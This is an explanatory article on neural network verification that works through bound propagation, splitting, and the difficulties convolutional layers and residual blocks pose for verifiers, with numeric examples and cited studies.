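# Neural network verification with unsupported layers: convolutions, residual blocks and what a proof about a simplified network means

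## What a verifier proves, and three ways it can fail

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, including untested ones. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs automatically. Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented one of the first in *Reluplex* (2017). It proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 neurons of the kind described below. A yearly verification competition has run since 2020, and the benchmarks in the latest round include an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

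Many networks contain layers that a given verifier does not support, or handles too imprecisely to prove anything. Convolutional layers and residual blocks, both common in image networks, cause many of these problems. A user can rewrite the network, approximate it, or remove these layers and retrain what is left. Each method can produce a valid proof about the resulting network, but how much of that proof applies to the original network depends on the method.

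### Networks and properties

A neural network is a graph of operations on numbers. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) starts with a very small one, in which the first node computes 2x + 1 and the second takes the larger of that value and zero, so the whole graph computes max(0, 2x + 1). Larger networks have more nodes and may branch and rejoin. Tools commonly exchange networks as ONNX files, which list the named operations and the connections between them.

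The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), leaves positive values alone and turns negative values into zero. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies an activation function such as ReLU. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights, the kernel, across an image, so each output depends on a small patch. Each output is still a weighted sum, so the layer can be written as a large matrix of mostly zeros. A residual block outputs x + f(x), where f is a stack of layers. A skip connection carries x around the stack to the addition, unchanged or only resized.

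A property pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must then meet. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a network f as satisfying the property if f(x) lies in the set Y for every x in the input region X. The standard example is robustness. Suppose the network labels an image x₀ "stop sign". X contains every image whose pixel values are all within ε of those in x₀, and Y contains every output in which "stop sign" scores higher than every other label. The property holds if changing each pixel value by at most ε cannot alter the label.

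Networks that output a number need a different condition. DAVE-2 is a 13-layer driving network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines properties requiring that if no pixel value differs by more than 2 from a given test image, the steering angle stays within 10 degrees of the angle recorded for that image. Testing cannot prove such a claim because there are too many possible images. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, so even if each could change only in whole steps, the region would hold up to 5^30,000 images.

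### Bounds, and splitting when the bounds are too loose

Verifiers compute with sets of inputs instead of checking inputs one by one. Bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer and computes limits on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the region. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit per neuron. It is the fastest of the main variants and gives the loosest limits, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

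This example uses a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y. The values entering the ReLUs are z₁ and z₂, and the values leaving them are h₁ and h₂. The input x ranges over [−1, 2].

| Quantity | How the network computes it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x | [−1, 2] |
| z₂ | −x | [−2, 1] |
| h₁ | ReLU(z₁) | [0, 2] |
| h₂ | ReLU(z₂) | [0, 1] |
| y | h₁ + h₂ | [0, 3] |

This network computes the absolute value of x, so its true output range is [0, 2]. The interval method gives an upper bound of 3 because it adds the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 2, to the largest h₂, which occurs at x = −1, even though no single input produces both. As Albarghouthi explains, intervals don't capture how one value relates to another, and this is the main reason they overestimate the output range.

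The upper limit of 3 on y proves the property y ≤ 3.5. The property y ≤ 2.5 is also true, but the limit is too high to prove it. No input violates this property, so a tool with only these bounds can't refute it either and must answer "unknown". Interval propagation is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, because a complete verifier, given enough time, always proves or refutes the property.

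The looseness comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative over the region. Both neurons are unstable when x ranges over [−1, 2]. If x ranges over [1, 2] instead, z₁ lies in [1, 2] and z₂ in [−2, −1], so the first ReLU acts as the identity and the second always outputs zero. Both neurons are then stable, meaning their input keeps one sign over the region, and a verifier can replace each with a linear function without losing accuracy.

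Splitting an unstable neuron into cases restores the lost precision. If z₁ ≥ 0, then x lies in [0, 2], the first ReLU is the identity, the second outputs zero, and y lies in [0, 2]. If z₁ ≤ 0, then x lies in [−1, 0], the first ReLU outputs zero, the second is the identity, and y lies in [0, 1]. In both cases y is at most 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5. One split was enough because fixing the sign of the first neuron's input also fixed the sign of the second's.

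In a larger network the verifier repeats this in a procedure called branch and bound. It computes bounds on a region and stops if they prove the property there or if it finds a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Otherwise it splits another neuron and treats the two halves separately. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that splitting on ReLUs ultimately yields a complete verifier. A network has finitely many neurons, so at worst the verifier fixes all of them. If linear inequalities describe the region and the output condition, the remaining problem is linear, and standard methods can decide it exactly.

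With n ReLU neurons, naive splitting can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 10^90 for the 300-neuron aircraft networks. Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. Finding stable neurons early therefore helps, since each one removes a possible split.

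### Three kinds of failure

**The tool rejects the network.** It may not support an operation, require a different file format, or accept only certain kinds of properties. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, paired 13 verifiers with 19 benchmarks and counted 223 pairings in which support seemed possible, but only 68 worked without help. In a typical case, Reluplex rejects DAVE-2 because it accepts only fully connected layers and DAVE-2 begins with five convolutional layers. Tools still reject some networks. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, could not process operations whose output size depends on the input.

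**The tool runs but reaches no verdict.** It returns "unknown" or runs out of time or memory. Shriver, Xu and colleagues ran the verifier Neurify on the original DAVE-2 network and got "unknown" for all ten steering properties, with each taking more than five and a half hours on average. On DroNet, a drone-steering network with over 475,000 neurons, the verifier Planet ran out of resources on all 20 properties, with a limit of 24 hours per property. Verifiers have improved a great deal since. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. But one of that year's benchmarks came from a run in which the same tool timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about convolutional image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. An "unknown" is not evidence against the property, since the true statement y ≤ 2.5 above also produced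 one.

**The tool returns a wrong answer.** If a tool wrongly reports a violation, a user can catch the error by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false proof is harder to catch because it comes with no such simple check. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for false proofs using 26 networks. Its developers planted 206 counterexamples in them and trained the networks so that ordinary attacks would miss them. If a verifier claims to prove a property that has a planted counterexample, the claim must be wrong.

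The competition's scoring treats an incorrect result as much worse than no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown", an error or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had at least one result in the incorrect column, but the column is a poor measure of false proofs because it also counts missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate accounts for 955 of the entries, and its developer reported a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

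### Which network the proof is about

Simplifying a network helps when a verifier rejects it or returns no verdict. It does not fix bugs in the verifier, and it introduces a new kind of error, since the verifier's answer may be correct for the simplified network but wrong for the original.

Shriver, Xu and colleagues, for example, removed all five convolutional layers from DAVE-2 and trained the remaining architecture to imitate the original. Reluplex then proved all ten steering properties for this smaller network, each in under a minute. The researchers state that their procedure does not guarantee that the two networks compute the same function, so the proofs do not establish that DAVE-2 has these properties.

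Whether a proof about the verified network also holds for the original depends on how the two are related. They may be equal, giving identical outputs on every input the proof covers, or the verified network may bound the original, so that its possible outputs include or enclose the original's. In both cases the proof carries over by logic alone. It does not if the networks are only similar, with outputs that are close on test data but no guarantee on other inputs.

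### Three operations called "linearise"

The word "linearise" causes confusion here, because researchers use it for operations that stand in quite different relations to the original network.

Shriver, Xu and colleagues use it for removing a skip connection, so that a residual block computing x + f(x) computes only f(x). The layout becomes linear, with one path instead of two. The ReLUs inside f stay, so the block is generally as non-linear as before, but it now computes a different function. If f is the absolute-value network above, the block outputs 4 at x = 2 before the change and 2 after it. Retraining may bring the outputs closer together, but it does not make them equal.

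A second use is replacing an activation with a linear function. Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, do this to shrink networks on which a verifier gives wrong answers, so that engineers can find the bug more easily. They pick one input, then replace the ReLUs that are active on it with the identity and the rest with zero. Applied to the absolute-value network at x = 2, this gives y = x. The new network is still correct at x = 2, but at x = −1 it outputs −1 instead of 1. That is acceptable for debugging, where the aim is a small network that still triggers the bug. For stable neurons, the same replacement is exact over the whole region.

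The third use is bounding an activation between two lines, called linear relaxation. The network keeps its ReLUs, and the lines exist only in the verifier's calculation. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual choice of an upper line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and a lower line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. In the example on [−1, 2], the upper lines are h₁ ≤ 2(z₁ + 1)/3 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/3. Substituting z₁ = x and z₂ = −x and adding gives y ≤ (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2 on the region. This proves y ≤ 2.5 without any split, because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve the dependence of both neurons on the same x. The bound is still loose at x = 0, where it allows an output of 4/3 while the network outputs 0.

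## Why convolutional layers cause trouble

A convolutional layer computes only weighted sums, so a verifier for fully connected ReLU networks could in principle treat it as a fully connected layer with mostly zero weights. In practice, the verifier's file format may have no way to describe a convolutional layer, or the equivalent fully connected weight matrix may be too large to store. Even without these problems, the verifier must handle the many ReLU neurons that convolutions produce.

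### A convolution as a matrix

Suppose a convolutional layer applies a 2-by-2 kernel to a 3-by-3 image. The image has pixels x₁ to x₉, numbered row by row, and the kernel has weights a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The kernel fits on the image in four positions, so the layer has four outputs. In the top left position it covers x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅, which gives y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₄ + dx₅. The other outputs apply the same four weights to the pixels in the other three positions.

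| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d |

The layer multiplies the image by this 4-by-9 matrix and adds a constant, the bias. Any function of this form is an affine map, including a fully connected layer before its activation. The matrix form gives exactly the same output as the convolution for every image. Only 16 of the 36 entries can be non-zero, and they hold four different weights. Changing the stride (how far the kernel moves between positions) or the padding (a border of zeros around the image) changes the pattern of zeros, but the map is still affine.

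*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) argues that many early verification methods wasted time by converting convolutions to fully connected layers. The waste is small for a 4-by-9 matrix but grows quickly with the size of the image.

### The cost in DAVE-2

Shriver and colleagues tried to verify a version of the DAVE-2 steering network that takes a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 values. The network's first layer has 24 kernels. Each covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 75 weights and one bias, and the layer has 24 × 76 = 1,824 learned parameters. With a stride of 2, each kernel fits in 48 positions in each direction, so the layer has 48 × 48 × 24 = 55,296 outputs.

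The full matrix has 30,000 × 55,296 entries, or about 1.66 billion. Each row has at most 75 non-zero entries, which is 0.25% of the row. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the full matrix takes 6.6 gigabytes, while the non-zero entries alone take about 17 megabytes.

The same arithmetic gives the figures for all five convolutional layers. The last column is the number of values in the original image that can affect a single neuron.

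| Layer | Kernel, stride | Output | Parameters | Entries in the full matrix | Image values per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×5, 2 | 48×48×24 | 1,824 | 1,659 million | 75 (0.25%) |
| 2 | 5×5, 2 | 22×22×36 | 21,636 | 963 million | 507 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 5×5, 2 | 9×9×48 | 43,248 | 68 million | 2,523 (8.4%) |
| 4 | 3×3, 1 | 7×7×64 | 27,712 | 12 million | 6,075 (20%) |
| 5 | 3×3, 1 | 5×5×64 | 36,928 | 5 million | 11,163 (37%) |

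The kernel sizes and strides come from *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* by Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), the original description of DAVE-2. Published totals confirm the layer sizes. The outputs in the table and the 1,325 neurons of the fully connected layers add up to 82,669, the neuron count that Shriver and colleagues give. NVIDIA's original network used a wider image of 66 by 200 pixels, and for that size the same method gives about 27 million connections and 250,000 parameters, as Bojarski and colleagues report.

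### Limits of the software

Reluplex's file format supports only fully connected layers, but a user could get around this by writing each convolution as a matrix. Planet's format is more flexible, since it describes each neuron as a linear combination of other neurons, and Shriver and colleagues could translate convolutional networks into it. But translation doesn't make the verification problem smaller, and Planet still ran out of resources on DroNet. Reluplex would probably do no better on a converted DAVE-2, which has far more neurons than the aircraft networks Reluplex was built for.

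Neurify accepts convolutions, but its code requires a fixed layout. Shriver and colleagues explain in *DNNV* that the convolutional layers must come first and the fully connected layers after them, all with ReLU activations. A network that puts a convolution after a fully connected layer does not fit this layout, even though Neurify supports each type of layer in it. Network size also matters. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced Neurify, reports that the tool scales to networks with more than 10,000 ReLU neurons. The DAVE network in its tests had 10,276, about an eighth as many as the version above.

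An ONNX file can store padding as a setting of the convolution or as a separate operation. Many verifiers accept the setting but reject the separate operation, although the two compute the same thing.

A programmer could remove all of these limits without any new mathematics. Memory is a harder problem because it depends on how the verifier represents its bounds. The more precise forms of bound propagation work backwards. They bound a neuron by a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, then replace each of those neurons by its own linear bound, and continue until only input values remain. When this is done for a whole layer at once, each step is a matrix multiplication. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives a total of about n²N³ operations for n layers of up to N neurons each, if the matrices are full, so doubling the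 width of every layer multiplies the work by eight. The paper also reports that standard matrix code for graphics processors (GPUs) ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

### Keeping the convolution during bound propagation

Most entries in these matrices are zero, and later methods avoid storing them. A neuron in the second layer of DAVE-2 depends on a 5-by-5 patch of the first layer, which in turn depends on a 13-by-13 patch of the image. With three channels, that patch has 507 values, so the neuron's bound needs 507 coefficients instead of 30,000.

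CNN-Cert keeps every bound in this windowed form. Going back through a ReLU multiplies each coefficient by the slope of a bounding line. Going back through a convolution combines the coefficients with the kernel and produces a slightly larger window. The coefficients differ between positions because the ReLUs have different bounds, but they stay within the window.

For a network with m layers, each with n kernels of size k by k, and an image of r by r pixels, Boopathy and colleagues give CNN-Cert's running time as proportional to r²m⁶k⁴n³. Verifying the equivalent fully connected network takes time proportional to r⁶m²n³. The second divided by the first is (r/mk)⁴, so CNN-Cert's advantage is large for big images and shallow networks, and it disappears once the windows have grown to cover the whole image. The formula leaves out constant factors, but the measurements follow the same pattern.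 On a four-layer network with 20 kernels per layer for handwritten digits, CNN-Cert was about 10 times as fast as Fast-Lin, a similar method that uses full matrices. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, it was only about 5 times as fast.

Much of this gain comes from not storing zeros. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version of Fast-Lin that uses ordinary sparse matrices, and CNN-Cert was only 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast as that version. These timings are averages over just ten test images. Keeping the convolution does not make the bounds tighter. CNN-Cert certified the same amount of robustness as CROWN, an existing method for fully connected networks, when both used the same bounding lines for the ReLUs.

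**GPUPoly**, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, applies the same idea to DeepPoly, another method that bounds ReLUs between lines. For each neuron, it finds the dependence set, the earlier neurons that can affect it. In a convolutional network, this set is a block. If the block is W neurons wide in a layer with kernels of width f and stride s, it is (W − 1)s + f wide in the layer before. For the second layer of DAVE-2, this gives (5 − 1) × 2 + 5 = 13. GPUPoly packs the coefficients for each block into a small full matrix, which a GPU can multiply quickly.

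GPUPoly has the same precision as DeepPoly. On a normally trained convolutional network with 88,000 neurons, it cut the median time per image from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of dependence sets, because the older program ran on a CPU and already skipped zeros. GPUPoly was also about 900 times as fast on a fully connected network, which has no convolutions to exploit. The gain in capacity is clearer, because GPUPoly handled a 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons, more than five times the size at which the standard GPU code failed. That network classified only 356 of 1,000 test images correctly. GPUPoly proved robustness for 229 of those 356, and took a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image.

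**ImageStar** works forwards through the network, computing the set of possible images at each layer. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) represents each set as an anchor image plus a weighted sum of generator images, where the weights can vary within linear constraints. To compute a convolutional layer's possible outputs, the method applies the convolution to the anchor with the bias and to each generator without it. The result is exact because the convolution is affine.

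Suppose the 2-by-2 kernel from the first example has 1s in its top row and −1s in its bottom row, with no bias. The image has rows (5, 4, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 1). Its centre pixel can change by an amount α between −1 and 1, so the generator is an image with 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution of the anchor | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Convolution of the generator | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
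| Possible outputs | 5 − α | −α | α | 2 + α |

The last row describes exactly the set of possible outputs. It includes the constraint that y₂ and y₃ always add up to zero, which separate intervals for the two would lose.

Tran and colleagues compared ImageStar with their own version of DeepPoly on networks that classify handwritten digits, using an attack that darkened 15 to 25 pixels per image on average. On the largest network, ImageStar proved robustness for 99 or 100 of the 100 images in all nine settings. DeepPoly did so for 75 to 91 images in five settings and ran out of memory in the other four.

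*NNV* (2020), which describes the tool containing ImageStar, reports verifying VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. The input regions were extremely small. The tests used a picture of a bell pepper and an altered copy that fooled the network. One test applied 96% of the alteration and let that fraction grow by at most 0.0000002. Each proof therefore covers only the images along a very short line, far fewer than if every pixel could vary independently.

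ImageStar needs only one generator for such a line, but it would need one for each of the 30,000 values in a DAVE-2 image if they could all vary independently. Each generator would produce one column of the first layer's matrix, and together the columns would again hold 1.66 billion numbers. Tran and colleagues write that all methods, including theirs, scale to large networks only when the input set is small.

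### What remains: ReLUs and max pooling

In VGG19, the convolutions took very little of ImageStar's time. Most of it went to the 18 ReLU layers and five max-pooling layers, where the verifier had to solve many small optimisation problems to find which values could change sign or become the largest. The 3-by-3 example shows why. The convolution gave an exact answer in one step, but −α and α can each be positive or negative. The ReLUs that follow are therefore unstable, and an exact analysis has to split at α = 0.

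This difficulty is mathematical, so better storage does not remove it. Convolutions make it worse because they reuse a few weights at many positions. The first layer of DAVE-2 has only 1,824 parameters but feeds 55,296 ReLUs. By comparison, one fully connected neuron that takes the same image as input would need 30,001 parameters. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a convolutional network is to verify.

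The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it depends heavily on training. Müller and colleagues tested two networks with the same 18-layer architecture and 558,000 neurons. The first was trained against simulated attacks, and GPUPoly needed a median of 397 seconds per image. The second was trained with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove, and GPUPoly needed 17 milliseconds, even though each pixel could vary about 16 times as much. Networks trained in this second way have relatively few unstable neurons, and GPUPoly stops working on a neuron as soon as it has shown the neuron to be stable. However, the second network was less accurate, classifying 372 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 823 for the first.

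Max pooling, which often follows a convolution, keeps only the largest value in each small window. Like ReLU, it requires splitting into cases. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a window holds the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The largest value is 4 + α when α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise. A 2-by-2 window can have up to four cases, one for each value that could be the largest, while a ReLU has only two. A user can rewrite max pooling exactly with ReLUs, but the cases remain. Average pooling doesn't require splitting into cases because it is affine.

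Max pooling may also loosen the bounds of methods that do not split. Boopathy and colleagues tested a small digit classifier with and without pooling. Using CNN-Cert, they certified that pixel changes of up to 0.012 could not alter the label with pooling, and changes of up to 0.027 could not alter it without pooling. Yet the attacks they tried needed changes of 0.17 to fool the version with pooling and only 0.12 to fool the version without it. The lower certified figure is therefore probably due more to looser bounds than to a weaker network, although the two versions also differ in the size of their later layers.

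## Why residual blocks cause trouble

A residual block outputs x + f(x). Addition is affine, so it is no harder to handle than the convolutions and ReLUs inside f. The block causes trouble because x reaches the addition both directly and through f. Many verifiers store a network as a list in which each layer feeds only the next one, and a residual block does not fit into such a list. A verifier that supports the block can still lose precision at the addition if it treats x and f(x) as independent.

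### A branch in a program built for a chain

In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) call a network sequential if every layer between the input and the output has exactly one predecessor and one successor. Residual networks are not sequential. Zhong and colleagues write that many well-known tools struggle with complicated architectures. To address this, they rewrite the network as an equivalent sequential one.

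A small block with two convolutions shows where a program written for chains goes wrong.

| Position | Operation | Takes its input from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block input x | Earlier layers |
| 1 | Convolution | 0 |
| 2 | ReLU | 1 |
| 3 | Convolution | 2 |
| 4 | Addition | 3 and 0 |

Residual blocks can cause trouble as soon as the verifier reads the network file, because ONNX uses the same "Add" operation for a skip connection and for adding a constant bias. A parser written for networks without branches may accept only a constant as the second input and stop when it finds the output of another layer. Stopping is safer than ignoring the second input, because the program would then verify f(x) instead of x + f(x), and its proofs could be false for the original network.

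Residual blocks also break layer indexing. A program that always takes the input of position k from position k − 1 works up to position 3, but the addition also needs x, from position 0. If the program discards each layer's bounds once it has computed the next layer's, the bounds on x are gone before the addition. Both faults are easy to fix by storing each layer's predecessors and keeping the bounds on x until the addition.

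Backward substitution, which replaces each layer's neurons with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's neurons, needs a larger change. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a program that applies backward substitution to a chain of layers. It lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input check robustness together without showing each other their data. At each step, the program holds a matrix of coefficients for the neurons of a single layer.

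In the small block, one step back through the addition gives an expression in the outputs of positions 3 and 0. A matrix for a single layer cannot hold the coefficients for both. The program has to save the coefficients of x, follow the other route back through f to x, and then add the two sets of coefficients.

### How intervals lose the link between the routes

Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and f computes −x. The block outputs x − x, which is 0 for every input. Interval propagation gives [0, 1] for the skip connection and [−1, 0] for f, which add up to [−1, 1]. Reaching the upper limit of 1 would require x = 1 on the skip connection and x = 0 inside f at the same time.

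Backward substitution avoids this error because it doesn't compute a separate range for the skip connection or the route through f. It starts from the output y = 1 · x + 1 · f(x). The skip connection contributes a coefficient of 1 for x, and the route through f contributes −1. These sum to 0, so the bound is y = 0, which is exact.

This works whenever f is affine over the input region, including when f contains ReLUs that are all stable. For example, f(x) = −ReLU(x) equals −x on [0, 1].

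### What unstable ReLUs leave loose

If x ranges over [−1, 1] instead, the ReLU in f(x) = −ReLU(x) is unstable. The block now outputs x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its true range is [−1, 0]. Interval propagation gives [−2, 1].

On this range, the usual bounding lines for ReLU(x) are (x + 1)/2 above and αx below. The output is therefore at least x − (x + 1)/2, which is never below −1, and at most x − αx, which can reach 1 − α. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit equals the true maximum, 0, only when α = 1. When α = 0, the upper limit is 1.

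The skip connection changes which slope is best. For f alone, α = 0 gives the exact upper limit of 0, while α = 1 gives 1. For the whole block, these results are reversed. A verifier that chooses slopes using f alone can therefore choose the worst one for the block. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bounds, rather than fixing them in advance, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

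Choosing better slopes is not always enough. Let x range over [−1, 2] and let f(x) = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1). The block's output, x + f(x), rises from −1 to 0, falls back to −1 and rises to 0 again.

| Method | Range for the block's output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−5, 4] |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | [−1.67, 0.67] |
| Linear bounds after one split at x = 0 | [−1, 0] |
| True range | [−1, 0] |

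The linear bounds recover most of the precision that the interval bounds lose. The remaining error comes from the two unstable ReLUs, and a split removes it, as it would in a network without skip connections.

Measurements on small residual networks are consistent with this. Boopathy and colleagues ran CNN-Cert on handwritten-digit classifiers with two, three and four residual blocks. They compared the largest pixel change CNN-Cert could prove harmless with the change an attack needed to alter the label. The smallest harmful change lies between the two.

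| Residual blocks | Proved harmless | Attack succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0202 | 0.0423 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.0166 | 0.0676 | 4.1 |

The gap grows with the number of blocks, but the skip connections may not be the reason. On digit classifiers with four or five convolutional layers and no skip connections, the same ratio was between 3.0 and 4.4. These are averages over ten images, and the networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough. It provides no evidence that skip connections loosen linear bounds more than ordinary layers of the same depth.

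### Sensitivity over many blocks

Some methods prove robustness from a limit on how sensitive the whole network is, without computing bounds for each input region. They use the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

When the input to a residual block changes from x′ to x, the output changes by (x − x′) + (f(x) − f(x′)). The first term has length ‖x − x′‖ and the second has length at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. By the triangle inequality, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same bound from a general rule for branching networks.

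*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that a residual network is no longer a chain of layers but usually still a chain of blocks, so multiplying the blocks' limits gives a limit for the whole chain. With eight blocks and L = 0.5 in each, each block's limit is 1 + L = 1.5, and the chain's limit is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. To keep the chain's limit below 2, each f would need a Lipschitz constant of about 0.09 or less.

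The true sensitivity can be far below the upper bound. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) also proves that if L is below 1, each block multiplies distances by at least 1 − L. Two simple choices of f reach the upper and lower bounds.

| f(x) | What each block computes | Stretch after eight blocks |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1.5x | 25.6 |
| −x/2 | 0.5x | 0.0039 |

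Both functions have L = 0.5, so a method that uses only L must allow for a stretch of 25.6. For f(x) = −x/2, this is 6,561 times too high. Interval propagation overestimates by the same factor. If x starts in [0, 1], the interval grows by half its width at every block and ends up 25.6 wide, while the true range is only 0.0039 wide. Backward substitution multiplies x by 1 − 0.5 at each block and gives the exact range.

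The error matters because it shrinks the guarantee. To find how far an input can change with its label still guaranteed, the method divides the top score's lead over its rival by the Lipschitz constant of that lead. If the lead is 1, a constant of 25.6 guarantees the label only for changes smaller than 0.039, whereas the true constant of 0.0039 would guarantee it for changes up to 256.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that the bound 1 + L is usually loose for real blocks. It is tight only if the output of f points in the same direction as x, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. If a change in x and the resulting change in f(x) were always at right angles, a block with L = 0.5 would stretch distances by at most √1.25, or about 1.12, and eight blocks by about 2.4. A verifier cannot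 use these lower figures, because trained weights are not random and a proof has to cover the worst direction. Hu and colleagues instead designed a new architecture, LiResNet, in which f is a single convolution.

A method can find a tighter limit for ordinary blocks if it accounts for how f relates to the skip connection. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives such a limit for blocks with a single layer of activations. For ReLU, the idea is to write ReLU(z) as z/2 plus a remainder whose slope is always 1/2 or −1/2. The z/2 part is linear, so it can merge with the skip connection before the method measures any sizes.

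For the block x − ReLU(x), merging gives x − x/2 = x/2, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. The remainder adds at most another 1/2, so the limit for the block is 1. This limit is exact because the block passes negative inputs through unchanged. The simple rule gives 1 + 1 = 2. Over eight such blocks, the limit is 1 with merging and 256 with the simple rule. The new limit is never worse than the simple one, but the paper does not prove that it is the tightest possible.

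### Bound propagation on any graph

Early bound propagation methods handled residual blocks with formulas derived by hand. CNN-Cert treats a block with two convolutions as a single step in a sequence. Its formula for propagating bounds backward through the block combines the coefficients for f, then adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection. This preserves the dependency between the two paths, but the formula covers only blocks of that shape, so a different layout needs a new derivation and new code.

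Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, replaced these special cases with a general method and released it as the library auto_LiRPA. They compare the earlier situation to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients of each new network themselves. In auto_LiRPA, every type of operation has its own rule for turning a linear bound on its output into linear bounds on its inputs. A general procedure then applies these rules to any graph without loops:

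1. For each node, count the later nodes that use its output.
2. Give the network's output a coefficient of 1 (or the identity matrix, if there are several outputs) and every other node a coefficient of 0.
3. Take a node that has no unprocessed users left. Apply its rule, add the resulting coefficients to those its inputs already have, and lower the count of each input by one.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs have coefficients.

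In the block with f(x) = −x, the node x starts with a count of 2 because both the addition and f use it. The addition gives x a coefficient of 1 and lowers its count to 1, so the procedure does not yet continue past x. The route through f then adds −1 to the coefficient and lowers the count to 0. The procedure can now continue from x to earlier layers, with a coefficient of 0.

Adding the two coefficients of x before carrying them further back can make the bound tighter. Suppose the coefficients are +1 and −1, and x is the output of an unstable ReLU whose input z lies in [−1, 1]. If the program carried the coefficients back separately, it would need an upper line for the term +x and a lower line for the term −x. Together these give (z + 1)/2 − αz, which has an upper limit of 1/2 even with the best slope, α = 1/2. That bound is sound but loose, because the two terms cancel and the true value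 is 0. Adding the coefficients first gives exactly 0.

A method that supports any graph can still need a lot of computation. A backward pass for one output takes about as much computation as a gradient. But the lines for each ReLU depend on bounds for its input, and computing all of those this way takes a pass for every neuron. Xu and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which uses intervals for the inner layers and a backward pass only from the output. The hybrid loses the link between the routes whenever the interval pass reaches an addition, so the ReLU lines in later blocks can be looser than necessary.

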